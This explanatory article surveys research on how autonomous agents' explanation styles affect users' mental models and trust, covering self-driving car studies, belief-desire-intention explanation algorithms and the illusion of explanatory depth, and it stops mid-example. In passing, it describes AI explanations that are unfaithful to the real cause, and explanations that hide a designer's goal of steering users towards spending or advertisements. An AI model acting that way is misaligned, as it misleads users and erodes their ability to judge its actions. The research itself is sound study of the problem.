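# How an autonomous agent's style of explanation affects users' understanding and trust

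## What are explanation styles and mental models, and how are they measured?

An autonomous agent is a system, such as a robot, a vehicle or a piece of software, that chooses and carries out a sequence of actions without a person ordering each one. People who supervise such agents, ride in them or work beside them often want to know why the agent acted as it did. Explainable AI is the field that builds systems that can explain their actions, and part of the field studies how those explanations affect the people who read them. An action usually has several true explanations. The style of an explanation is the kind of content it gives, such as a goal or a cause, and how much of it.

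Experiments on explanation style measure whether users like an explanation, feel that they understand the agent, actually understand it, and trust it as much as it deserves. These four outcomes are easy to confuse, but an explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

### One stop, several explanations

A simulated inspection robot crossing a gas station from Point A to Point B slows down and stops before it arrives because its battery is low. Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023), in *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, showed people videos of such failures and wrote several explanations for each. The action, goal and context wordings in the table are theirs, and the history wording is a shortened version of theirs. The belief and contrast wordings are invented for the same stop.

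| Style | Wording | What the explanation names |
|---|---|---|
| Action-based | "I could not navigate on my planned path to my destination." | What the robot did, and nothing more |
| Goal-based | "My goal was to move from Point A to Point B." | The outcome the robot was trying to bring about |
| Belief-based | I judged that I had too little charge to reach Point B. | What the robot took to be true when it chose the action |
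| Context-based | I could not reach my destination "because I had been working hard previously and was low on power". | The circumstance that caused the behaviour |
| History-based | I left my start point, followed my path, then slowed to a stop. | What came before |
| Contrastive | I stopped here instead of driving on to Point B because my charge would not have covered the distance. | Why this happened and not something else |

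Goal-based explanations are also called teleological explanations. For this stop, the goal-based explanation gives so little information that Robb and colleagues used it as their control condition. It would give more if the robot had stopped on purpose, because it could then include the goal of stopping, such as saving enough charge to keep the radio on.

Belief and context explanations look almost alike in the table, and they give the same information as long as the robot's sensors work. If a broken battery gauge wrongly shows a low charge, "I judged that my charge was low" is true but "my charge was low" is false, and only the belief wording leads a technician towards the gauge. A contrastive explanation depends on its foil, the option the agent did not choose. For example, the robot should mention its battery when asked why it stopped here and not at Point B, but its route when asked why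 it stopped here and not at the charging dock.

Real explanations mix these elements. Kopecka, Such and Luck compare belief, goal and baseline explanations with a hybrid that gives both goal and belief in *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*. The longest wording that Robb and colleagues tested combines action, history and context. Explanations of the same style can also differ in soundness (how much accurate detail each reason carries) and completeness (how many of the relevant reasons appear). An explanation in any style can be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't report the process that actually produced the action. For example, a robot could give a fluent context-based explanation that it stopped because of its battery when the cause was a software bug.

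### Mental models

A mental model is a user's internal picture of what an agent does and how it works, used to predict and interpret the agent's behaviour. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, trace the idea to cognitive psychology. People build this picture as they use a system, drawing on their prior knowledge and expectations.

Researchers commonly distinguish between a functional mental model, which is knowledge of what a system does, and a structural one, which is knowledge of how it works inside. An operator with a functional model of the inspection robot knows that it halts when its charge runs low. An operator with a structural model might also know that the route planner compares the remaining charge with the estimated cost of the next leg. She could then work out that the robot will halt earlier when it carries a heavy sensor, without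 having seen it do so.

Operators of remote robots have little information for building either kind of model. Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and Hastie (2020), in *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots*, point out that these operators seldom designed the machine and often see it only as a moving dot on a screen. They link unclear models to wrong assumptions, misuse and over-trust. An operator who wrongly assumes the robot checks its battery before accepting a job could send it out half charged.

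A wrong mental model can also lead people to intervene when they should not. In *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, a review of 52 studies of robot failure, Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018) note that people sometimes mistake intended but unexpected behaviour for a malfunction. For example, someone may needlessly reset a robot that has stopped to let a person pass. People can also miss a real fault. An operator who has come to assume that the battery causes every halt will leave a robot with a seized motor where it stands. Honig and Oron-Gilad add that even trained roboticists often cannot tell from the symptoms what has gone wrong.

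Users can also be wrong about what software agents can do. Sanchez and colleagues describe a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files on a project's "gitignore" list, which tells version-control software what to skip. If the belief is false, the programmer may send sensitive data to an outside company without noticing.

### Trust and calibrated trust

In these experiments, trust is roughly users' willingness to rely on an agent because they expect it to do its job. More trust is not always better, since calibrated trust rises and falls with the agent's actual reliability. *Exploring Effectiveness of Explanations for Appropriate Trust* (Verhagen, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes explanations that help people trust appropriately from those that merely promote trust. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca,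 Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways trust can be miscalibrated. Users may over-rely on a system and fail to notice its errors, or they may rely on themselves and ignore its correct advice.

A user's average trust can match an agent's reliability even if she can't tell when its advice is good. In an invented example, an agent gives correct yes-or-no advice 80% of the time, and a user follows it 80% of the time but picks the occasions at random. She is right when she follows good advice (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) and when she rejects bad advice (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). That adds up to 68%, which is 12 percentage points lower than if she had always followed the advice. An explanation might help her tell good advice from bad, for example by revealing that the agent has misread something.

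### Four kinds of measure

Preference and satisfaction are the easiest measures to collect. Participants score an explanation on a scale or choose between two. Their answers give some indication of whether people would want the feature, but don't directly measure what they learned from it.

Self-rated understanding is nearly as easy to measure. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment marked on a five-point scale how far they agreed with "I understand how the AI made this recommendation." In earlier work on a chat assistant for underwater and other remote vehicles, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues had operators rate statements about their understanding of what a vehicle was doing and why, before and after an explanation. Ratings of both functional and structural understanding improved marginally. Such ratings measure how well users feel they understand a system, without testing whether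 their understanding is correct.

To test understanding, researchers need questions with right answers, such as what the agent will do next or what fault has occurred. Robb and colleagues had people watch a video, choose from a list what it showed, state their confidence from 0 to 100, read the robot's explanation, and then answer again. The researchers scored the changes in correctness and confidence separately and found that one explanation style raised confidence without improving diagnosis.

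Trust can be measured by questionnaire or by behaviour. Robb and colleagues used a seven-item trust scale at the end of the session. A behavioural measure records how often people follow or override the agent, and the informative cases are those in which the agent is wrong.

In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to write a cover letter under time pressure with an AI assistant that suggested sentences, some with planted spelling and grammar mistakes. Beforehand, some participants watched a video on how to use the assistant (a functional explanation), while others watched one that also explained how it works (a structural explanation). The researchers expected the structural explanation to make people more vigilant. In a pilot with eight participants, flawed suggestions made up 11% of those the structural group accepted, against 22% in the functional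 group. In the full experiment, however, the structural group tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions, and their letters contained more grammatical errors, even though they understood the system better and found it easier to use. Rismani and colleagues suggest overtrust as a possible reason. Measuring only understanding or only ease of use would have made the structural video look like the better choice.

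Some experiments combine several measures. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), participants answered multiple-choice questions with help from a virtual agent, rated their understanding after each scenario, and filled in a trust survey at the end. They also saw the correct answer and a running score after every question, which gave them a chance to correct an inflated view of what they knew. Comparing studies is difficult because the methods for drawing out a mental model rest on different assumptions about what a mental model is. Sanchez and colleagues list interviews, thinking aloud, teaching the system to someone else, comprehension scales, prediction tests, free drawing and card sorting among these methods.

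An invented example makes the gap between the measures concrete. A user reads a robot's explanations for an afternoon and then predicts its next action in ten new situations, giving her confidence each time. She gets 6 of 10 right, and her confidence averages 85%. Her overconfidence is the difference:

mean confidence − share correct = 85% − 60% = 25 percentage points

Suppose she also rates her satisfaction with the explanations 6 out of 7. A second user gives the same rating and has the same average confidence, but he predicts 9 of 10 actions correctly, which makes him underconfident by 5 points. Their satisfaction ratings are identical, even though he is ready to supervise the robot and she will be wrong in four cases out of ten while feeling fairly sure of herself.

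If each question offered only two possible actions, guessing would yield about 5 of 10, so a score of 6 would show almost no understanding. With only ten questions, luck can also easily move one user's score by a point or two. Her average confidence doesn't show whether she was less confident on the four questions she missed. If she was, she has at least some sense of when to check.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

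Asking people whether they understand something can be unreliable, because people believe they can explain how things work in more depth than they can. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this effect the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002, and their finding has held up well. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding and rated how well they knew the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's account, and rated themselves again. Ratings fell once people had tried to explain. Later researchers calculated from two of the original studies that the drop was about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49). It was larger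 for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reviews the proposed causes, one of which is that people may mistake knowing what an object does for knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* makes a similar point about everyday language. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker wants to know which button to press, not how radio waves work. Similarly, a user with a decent functional model of a robot may report having a structural one.

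Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether AI explanations produce the illusion of explanatory depth. Participants played private lenders on a fictional loan platform, where a machine-learning model predicted each borrower's risk of default. The explanations showed how far each fact about the borrower pushed the prediction up or down from the average of 32%. Having three or more dependents, for example, lowered one applicant's predicted risk by 7 percentage points. Forty people took part over video with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers took part alone. All participants explored the explanations, wrote down how they thought the model behaved, took a prediction test and then saw their results. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage, and the crowd workers also rated it before seeing any explanation.

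| Mean self-rated understanding | With moderator | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model behaves | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. Six asked for the model's prediction in one of five bands, and two asked which of three applicants the model rated as the highest or lowest risk, so guessing would give about 1.9 correct answers (6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3). The moderated group averaged 2.85 and the crowd workers 2.66, so people had learned something, but not much. By the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the crowd workers rated their understanding lower than they had right after exploring the explanations. The crowd workers' final ratings were lower than the ones they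 gave before seeing any explanation.

The two groups lost confidence at different moments. People watched by a moderator spent almost ten minutes on the explanations, and writing out their understanding was enough to lower many of their ratings. The crowd workers spent under four minutes. Their ratings changed little after they wrote their accounts and took the test, and fell by a full point only when they saw their scores.

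Chromik and colleagues had no comparison group that rated its understanding repeatedly without being tested, and Meyers and colleagues warn that second ratings are often lower than first ones simply because people are rating themselves again. That effect cannot easily explain the crowd workers' ratings, which held steady for three rounds and fell in the fourth. A more serious limit is that nobody took the prediction test without explanations, so the experiment cannot show how much the explanations improved real understanding. It also used a loan model and numerical explanations, not an agent that acts over time and gives its reasons in sentences. The illusion is general enough in people that robots' explanations probably produce it too, but this is an inference. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the problem will grow as answers from AI become easier to get.

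### When the test is not the task

A prediction test avoids the weakness of self-ratings, but it has the weakness of being artificial. Buçinca and colleagues call it a proxy task, meaning one that stands in for the work people would really do with the system. They compared two kinds of explanation in both a proxy task and a real one. A simulated AI judged from photographs whether the fat content of a meal exceeded a given percentage, and it was right 75% of the time. For half of the 24 photographs, it explained its judgment by showing four similar plates ("inductive" explanations), and for the other half by listing the main ingredients it had recognised ("deductive" explanations). In the proxy task, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, 102 people made the decision themselves, 65 of them with the AI's advice and explanations and the rest with advice alone or no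 AI.

In the proxy task, people trusted the AI more when it showed example plates, and 62% preferred that version. In the real task, 63% instead preferred the ingredient lists, and trust was higher with them too (3.68 against 3.44 on a five-point scale). The differences are modest, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

The type of explanation affected performance in the real task but not in the proxy task, where prediction accuracy was 64% with either type. When the AI was wrong in the real task, people reached the right answer 63% of the time with example plates and 48% of the time with ingredient lists. When the AI was right, they did about equally well with both (78% and 81%). Participants preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, even though these left them more exposed to the AI's mistakes, and their self-rated understanding did not differ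 between the two.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort explains the reversal. Predicting an AI's decision from its explanation requires studying the explanation, whereas someone who only has to judge a plate of food can skim the explanation and follow the advice. A small follow-up fits this account. When 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, which forced them to pay attention, 8 preferred the example plates, as people had in the proxy task.

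The lesson applies only partly to autonomous agents. The operator of an inspection robot has to predict what it will do next to decide whether to intervene, so prediction is part of her actual job. But she may be watching six robots at once, so a laboratory test that makes her study one explanation at a time will overstate how much she learns from explanations at work.

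## Do people explain machines by their goals, as they explain people?

The distinction between goal-based and belief-based explanations comes from research on how people explain one another. The psychologist Bertram Malle developed much of the theory. His *Folk Theory of Mind* (2005) treats everyday reasoning about mental states as the foundation of human social cognition. If people explain machines the same way, a robot that names its goals and beliefs gives users the kind of explanation they expect, though it may not help them understand the robot.

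### Reasons and causes

In Malle's theory, how people explain an act depends on whether they think it was intentional. If they think a woman acted on purpose, as when she chooses a book, they look for her reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires that led her to form the intention. If they think she did not mean to do it, as when she slips on ice, they look only for a cause.

People can also explain intentional acts without giving reasons. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, describes enabling factors, which explain how an action succeeded rather than why the person intended it. Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, add the causal history of reasons, which is the background that gave the person their beliefs and desires. The examples in the table are invented.

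| Kind of explanation | A woman takes an umbrella | A delivery robot takes the lift |
|---|---|---|
| Desire, or goal | She wanted to stay dry. | It was trying to reach the third floor. |
| Belief | She thought it would rain. | It judged that the ramp was blocked. |
| Causal history of reasons | She grew up in a rainy town. | Its makers trained it in buildings with lifts. |
| Enabling factor | The umbrella hung by the door. | The lift doors stayed open long enough. |
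| Mere cause (of an unintended slip or skid) | The floor was wet. | The floor was wet. |

Speakers can state a belief with or without a phrase such as "she thought" or "it judged". "It took the lift because the ramp was blocked" is still a belief explanation in Malle's scheme, because a blocked ramp can affect a robot's deliberate choice only if the robot has registered it. Many context-based explanations are therefore also belief explanations.

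Goals are usually easier to infer from an action than beliefs are. Kopecka and colleagues, summarising Malle, explain that context and culture limit what people are likely to want in a given situation more than they limit what people believe. Anyone who sees a man running towards a bus can guess that he wants to catch it, but it is much harder to guess that he believes it is the last bus of the night. This suggests that someone watching a robot will often know its goal already but not its belief. In experiments that Miller reviewed, however, people gave desires priority in explanations and left out beliefs that were already apparent to the listener.

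Citing a belief also makes the actor look more rational, because a belief suggests that the actor has considered the circumstances and the alternatives, while wanting something takes no thought. Malle argues that speakers sometimes cite beliefs as reasons to create this impression. A robot that cites its beliefs could therefore seem more thoughtful than its software warrants, even if those beliefs are all accurate.

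### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of why it can be sensible to explain a machine by its goals. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics, and the design stance uses knowledge of what its makers built it to do. The intentional stance is to treat the system as an agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do whatever is rational given them.

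Datteri (2026) illustrates the intentional stance with a robot vacuum cleaner. An observer credits it with a desire to reach the kitchen and a belief that its battery needs charging. To predict what it will do, the observer must also assume that it acts rationally on both, perhaps by visiting its dock first. Critics consider this assumption too strong, because people credit one another with minds even though they regularly see one another reason badly. They cite, for example, the Wason selection task, in which people often choose the wrong cards to test a rule. A robot with a software fault raises the same problem, because it may not act on its goal and belief even when both are clear to the observer.

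People can take the intentional stance towards a robot, ascribing beliefs to it in Dennett's sense, without thinking that those beliefs really exist, as Datteri (2025) explains in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*. Experiments that record people saying "the car wanted to turn" therefore show how they talk and reason about cars, but not whether they think a car really has desires.

### The case for robots that give reasons

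Maartje de Graaf and Malle argued in 2017 that autonomous systems should explain themselves as people do. As Thellman and de Graaf restate the argument, people readily see robots as agents with minds and interpret behaviour through the everyday concepts of belief, desire and intention, so explanations in those terms should suit them better than a decision tree or other format made for engineers. Thellman and de Graaf conclude that a robot must at least be able to distinguish its intentional actions from accidents, and to give reasons for its intentional actions and causes for its accidents. For example, a robot that drops a cup because its gripper slipped should cite the slip, not a goal.

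In 2019 de Graaf and Malle compared people's explanations of robot and human behaviour. People used the same explanatory tools for both, although not always equally often. A later experiment suggests that people associate some mental states with robots more readily than others. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) examined what explanations people expect from robots, and found that most of the human-like ones mentioned perception, desire or thinking, while very few mentioned feelings or choice.

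These findings support the premise that people explain robots' behavior in mental terms. The recommendation also assumes that people will understand a machine more accurately if it answers in those terms. Thellman and de Graaf say people will probably be "comfortable" with such explanations, but that is a claim about liking the explanations rather than understanding the machine.

### Explaining a self-driving car

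Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, ran the most detailed test of whether people also prefer to receive such explanations. They made 14 animated driving scenes seen from above, each 5 to 15 seconds long, with one car coloured blue. In one, the blue car slows at a corner where a building blocks its view, turns right, and stops for pedestrians at a crossing. In another, it brakes sharply when a ball rolls into the road, and then a child emerges from behind a truck.

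In the first study, 54 people each watched seven scenes, learned where the blue car was going, and wrote four responses to each scene:

- A descriptive prompt asked what the car did.
- A teleological prompt asked why it acted as it did "over different actions to reach its goal".
- A mechanistic prompt asked how the scenario influenced the car to take its actions.
- A counterfactual prompt asked for changes to the scenario that would make the car act differently.

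The researchers told half of the writers that the vehicle was a "self-driving car" and the other half only that it was a "car". After removing unusable answers, they had 1,347 responses.

The writers often mentioned purposes without being asked. Of the 361 responses to the descriptive prompt, 138 (38%) contained wording such as "in order to" or "waited to". Most responses to the other three prompts (73% of 986) mixed at least two kinds of explanation.

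A second group of 382 people rated those 986 explanations. Each person saw one scene and scored 13 explanations of it on five-point scales, so every explanation received five to seven ratings. Scores for satisfaction, completeness and sufficient detail were so closely correlated that the researchers averaged them into one measure of quality.

Responses to the teleological prompt earned higher quality ratings than responses to the counterfactual prompt (β = 0.09, 95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.13), and responses to the mechanistic prompt did just as well (β = 0.10, interval 0.05 to 0.14). Here β is the estimated effect of the prompt in a statistical model that allows for differences between scenes, explanations and raters. These effects are small, and how well someone wrote an explanation evidently mattered much more than which prompt they were answering. Among the example explanations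 that Gyevnar and colleagues print for the pedestrian crossing scene, ratings range from about 2 to almost 5 within the teleological style alone. The lowest-rated one was only that the car "just followed the directions", while the highest-rated one mentioned traffic laws and the pedestrians' safety.

Length doesn't explain why the counterfactual responses did worse. Raters generally preferred longer explanations, and the counterfactual responses were the longest, at about 25 words on average.

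The effects on trust were even smaller, at 0.04 for both the teleological and the mechanistic prompt, and the interval for the teleological prompt included zero. The trust question measured whether raters felt the explanation helped them judge when to trust the car, rather than how much they trusted it.

Raters also judged how much each explanation was about the car's goals, desires or intentions. This score, which the researchers call perceived teleology, predicted explanation quality better than any other feature they measured. They tested this by removing one feature at a time from the statistical model and comparing the fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), where a higher number means a worse fit.

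| Feature removed from the model | AIC when predicting quality | AIC when predicting trust |
|---|---|---|
| The car's goals, desires or intentions | 14,262 | 14,712 |
| Road layout and traffic laws | 14,139 | 14,633 |
| Actions of other road users | 14,108 | 14,577 |

Removing the goals worsened the results most in both columns. Even among responses to the counterfactual and mechanistic prompts, raters gave higher quality scores to explanations they saw as more purposeful. This is only a correlation, though. The same person scored purposefulness and quality within a minute or so, and someone who liked an explanation may have scored it generously on everything. The comparison between prompts is better evidence of cause and effect, and it showed only a small advantage for asking about goals, no greater than for asking about causes.

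### Human and automated drivers

Explanations written about a "self-driving car" and about a "car" received similar ratings for quality and perceived teleology. The Bayes factors were 0.02, which means the data were about 50 times more likely if the label made no difference than if it did. Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that describing a machine's behaviour in terms of its purposes carries no penalty.

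Their design supports a narrower conclusion, that people write about a machine's purposes as readily as about a human driver's, which fits what de Graaf and Malle found. Only the writers received different labels for the vehicle. The raters' questions always called it self-driving, even when the writer had been thinking of an ordinary car. The study therefore can't show whether readers would accept "it wanted to let them cross" more easily about a person than about a machine.

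### Why counterfactuals won elsewhere

In earlier experiments, counterfactual explanations had done better than causal ones. In a study by Celar and Byrne (2023), described by Gyevnar and colleagues, participants saw an algorithm decide whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Some decisions came with a causal explanation, such as "This person is over the limit because they drank five units." Others came with a counterfactual, such as "If this person had drunk three units, they would have been under the limit." Participants found the counterfactuals more satisfying. According to Gyevnar and colleagues, counterfactuals are also better at helping users predict what such systems will decide.

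Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how people see the two systems. An alcohol calculator follows a simple rule, so people don't need to think of it as an agent. A self-driving car is complex enough to prompt people to take the intentional stance, and they then want to know the purpose of its actions. A standard counterfactual, such as "if there had been no pedestrians, the car would not have stopped", changes the cause and doesn't mention a purpose. Changing the action instead gives "if the car had not stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians", which shows why the car stopped.

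Their data only partly support this account. If counterfactual responses did worse because they lacked purpose, responses about causes should also have done somewhat worse than responses about goals, but they did equally well. That test is weak because many writers included purposes in their causal explanations. Stronger evidence is that the teleological prompt kept its advantage over the counterfactual one even after the researchers accounted for how much purpose raters saw in each response, so something besides purpose must have contributed.

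One possible reason for this result is the wording of the prompts. The teleological and mechanistic prompts asked people to explain the car's behaviour. The counterfactual prompt asked them to describe changes to the scene, and added that the car's new actions need not be the best ones. Raters then judged all the answers as explanations of why the car had behaved as it did. Some answers were unlikely to be rated highly on that basis, such as one noting that the car could have kept going and might have hit someone. The teleological prompt was also contrastive, since it asked why the car took these actions "over different actions". The experiment therefore gives no reason to reject contrastive explanations in general.

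Another possible explanation is how much readers learn from each counterfactual. Suppose the alcohol algorithm has a single threshold and the drinkers are otherwise identical. A reader who learns that five units is over the limit knows only that the threshold is below five. If they also learn that three units would have been under it, they know the threshold is between three and five, and can predict that someone who drank two units will pass. The counterfactual about pedestrians adds little, because most drivers already know that cars don't stop at empty crossings. They learn more from the goal of not hitting anyone, since it also covers a cyclist or a dog.

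Both candidates are compatible with the intentional stance. Gyevnar and colleagues' explanation is plausible but untested, because neither experiment varied the system's complexity or whether people saw it as an agent. A direct test would give two groups equally informative explanations of the same system, but describe it to one group as a fixed rule and to the other as an agent with goals.

### Whose goal is it?

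An explanation that names a machine's goal can divert attention from the goals of the people who built it. *Who Am I Dealing With?* (Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered, 2025) gives the example of a recommendation system whose stated goal is to suggest products the user will like, while its designer wants the user to spend more money. An explanation based on the stated goal can be accurate and still mislead. Gyevnar and colleagues similarly worry that a company could describe a crash as the car's own choice, drawing attention away from its engineers.

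Caglar and colleagues propose a two-part explanation. The first part gives the user the facts about the robot that show why its plan is the best one available, such as its being too wide for a certain gap. The second part reveals the designer's influence. It shows that every optimal plan in the present environment also serves the designer's goal, then identifies something under the designer's control that could have been changed to allow an optimal plan that didn't serve that goal. The method assumes that the explainer already has a hypothesis about the designer's goal. Since designers may prefer to hide their goals, Caglar and colleagues expect users would have to run such a system independently.

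The researchers tested the idea with 120 people in three equal groups. In each of six scenarios, a robot recommended a route to a flag, and the participant accepted it or chose another. The researchers, acting as the designer, had arranged the robots and obstacles so that the recommended route passed advertisements, each of which added a few seconds. Participants received a fixed payment, so watching advertisements lowered their hourly earnings. One group got no explanations, another got the robot's reasons, and the third got those reasons plus a statement that the designer wanted the robot to pass the advertisements.

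Revealing the designer's goal raised trust. Average trust in the designer was 0.65 without explanations, 0.71 with the robot's reasons and 0.77 with the designer's goal as well. Trust in the robot also rose, from 0.74 to 0.76 and then 0.81, though the second increase was only marginally significant. People were much less likely to choose the safe route without advertisements when they knew the designer's goal as well as the robot's reasons. With two routes, the share of times they chose it fell from 55.8% to 18.3%. With a third route that the robot could not get through, it fell from 35% to 9.2%.

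These choices count as failures only if participants wanted to save time, and many apparently did not. One wrote that the designer wanted the advertisements shown and that avoiding them might mean "failing the brief". Losing a few seconds may have mattered too little to set participants against the designer. Their comments still support the objection. People who received only the robot's reasons were puzzled that it kept choosing routes with advertisements, while those who knew the designer's goal could explain why it did. Disclosing that goal seems to have improved participants' understanding without making them more inclined to protect their own interests.

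### Beliefs the robot does not have

Explaining a robot's behavior in terms of beliefs and desires may also lead people to credit it with human qualities it lacks. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) acknowledges this argument, but defends explanations that fit users' ways of thinking, whether or not an AI can truly have mental states.

Thellman and de Graaf report a case in which people over-attributed beliefs. They showed 155 people a video of a person trying to trick Pepper, a humanoid robot, by moving a ball from under a blue cup to under a red one while Pepper looked away. Of the viewers, 19% explained Pepper's behaviour by a belief that the person was deceiving it. This is a second-order belief, a belief about what someone else thinks or intends. Robots arguably act on first-order beliefs, about things such as balls and cups, and have no working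 model of other minds.

The viewers who credited Pepper with this suspicion were also less willing to accept unfair offers from it in a negotiation task. There were about 30 of them, and the researchers did not randomly assign their interpretation, so some other trait might explain both responses. Research on the topic is also new, as Thellman, Koenders and colleagues (2024) note in *Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?* Still, the finding shows that ordinary belief explanations leave something out. A viewer who hears "I thought the ball was under the blue cup" learns what Pepper believed about the ball, but not whether Pepper can suspect anyone of moving it.

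### Good ratings and good predictions

Dennett defends the intentional stance on the grounds that it helps people predict behavior, but Gyevnar and colleagues measured only what people thought of the explanations. They acknowledge that we don't yet know whether explanations in terms of goals help anyone predict what a self-driving car will do. Ratings and performance can diverge, as they did in the food experiments by Buçinca and colleagues.

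People also may not always be able to predict what a robot will do from what it believes. *Some Adults Fail the False-Belief Task When the Believer Is a Robot* (2020) used the Sally-Anne test from developmental psychology. In the usual version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The child must say where Sally will look when she returns. The right answer is the basket, because Sally does not know the marble has moved. Some adults answered incorrectly when a robot took Sally's place.

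Participants may have been unsure what the robot could detect, since it might have a camera in the room or a tracker on the marble. A belief-based explanation could remove that doubt by stating where the robot thinks the marble is, while a goal-based explanation, such as "I want to find the marble", would leave them just as unsure.

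## How does an agent generate an explanation of its own action?

An agent can name its goals and beliefs only if its software represents them or someone supplies them from outside. The simplest case is a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, whose programmers explicitly write its beliefs (statements about the world), desires (goals) and intentions (plans it has committed to). *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) describes how such an agent decides what to do. Each plan in its library has a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. When an event matches the trigger and the agent's beliefs satisfy the condition, the agent adopts the plan. Each step is either an action or a smaller task with its own plan.

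### Goal-plan trees

Researchers represent such a set of plans as a goal-plan tree. The main goal is at the top, sub-goals branch out below it, and each branch ends in an action. For some goals, the agent must do everything on the branches below, often in a fixed order. For others, the agent chooses between options, some of which may be available only under certain conditions. Actions have preconditions, which must be true beforehand, and postconditions, which become true afterwards.

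*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) uses the example of an agent that wants coffee at a university. The kitchen coffee is free but bad, and the machine there needs a staff card. A colleague, Ann, has decent free coffee in her office, and a shop sells good but expensive coffee.

- **Get coffee** (choose one)
  - **Get kitchen coffee**, if a staff card is available (in order)
    - **Get a staff card** (choose one)
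      - Get own card, if the agent has one
      - Get a colleague's card, if a colleague is available
    - Go to the kitchen
    - Get coffee from the machine
  - **Get office coffee**, if Ann is in her office (in order)
    - Go to the office
    - Get a coffee pod
    - Make coffee
  - **Get shop coffee**, if the agent has money (in order)
    - Go to the shop
    - Pay
    - Get coffee

The goals are in bold and the actions in plain type. Getting coffee from the kitchen machine has two preconditions, holding a card and being in the kitchen, which the two earlier steps satisfy.

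### Three fixed rules

Around 2010, Maaike Harbers, Joost Broekens and their colleagues generated explanations by applying fixed rules to trees like this one. Each rule takes the explanation from one place near the action in the tree. The table shows the answers that three of these rules give to the question "Why did you get your own card?" The wording of the answers is invented.

| Rule | What the explanation cites | Answer |
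|---|---|---|
| Parent goal | The goal directly above the action | I wanted to get a staff card. |
| Triggering belief | The condition directly above the action | I had a card of my own. |
| Next action | The step that follows | I was going to go to the kitchen. |

In *Explaining Robot Behaviour*, Kaptein (2020) applied the parent-goal and triggering-belief rules to a robot that helps children manage diabetes. One of the robot's actions is to tell a child to take dextrose during a "hypo", when blood sugar is too low. Using the parent goal, the robot explains this action as "I want to teach Jimmy how to successfully cope with hypos". The triggering belief is that Jimmy does not yet know how to correct his blood sugar. Kaptein limited each explanation to a single goal or belief to avoid giving people too much information.

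These rules are easy to program, but the explanations they produce depend on how the designer drew the tree. "I wanted to get a staff card" is a poor explanation for getting one because it only repeats the action. If the designer had drawn two separate kitchen plans, one for each card, the parent goal would have been to get kitchen coffee, even though the agent would behave the same way. The rules also leave out alternatives, such as the office coffee the agent could not get because Ann was out. Winikoff and Sidorenko, in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, found evidence that explanations with a single factor are too short.

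### A general algorithm

*Why Bad Coffee?* (Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues) replaces the fixed rules with an algorithm that searches the whole tree and produces a set of factors, each of which is a desire, a belief or a valuing. Valuings, a third kind of reason in Malle's theory, express a positive or negative attitude to an action or its outcome. In the algorithm, a valuing is a preference for one option over another.

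Winikoff's later version of the algorithm takes the tree and a record of what the agent did. If the action is not in the record, the answer is "I didn't". Otherwise the algorithm works through five steps:

1. **Collect the desires.** These are the goals above the action in the tree. The algorithm leaves out goals that offer a choice, because the chosen option is more informative. "I wanted kitchen coffee" already implies "I wanted coffee".
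2. **Collect the preconditions** of the action and of everything the agent did before it. The algorithm leaves out any that the agent's own earlier steps were bound to bring about. For example, an agent that bought coffee need not mention being at the shop, since it had just gone there.
3. **Collect the conditions** on the action and on the goals above it. These are beliefs that made the chosen route possible.
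4. **Collect the reasons that ruled out other options.** At each choice above the action, these are the conditions that did not hold.
5. **Collect the valuings.** If another option was available at one of these choices and the agent did not take it, the algorithm adds a preference for the option it took.

Steps 4 and 5 apply in full only when the agent was free to choose among the options. If the agent had to try options in a fixed order, the algorithm includes only the earlier options that were unavailable and adds no preference. If the options exclude one another, the algorithm includes none of the others, because the condition on the chosen option already implies that they failed.

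Suppose the agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. A colleague's card is also available, the agent has money, and Ann is out. A user asks, "Why did you get your own card?"

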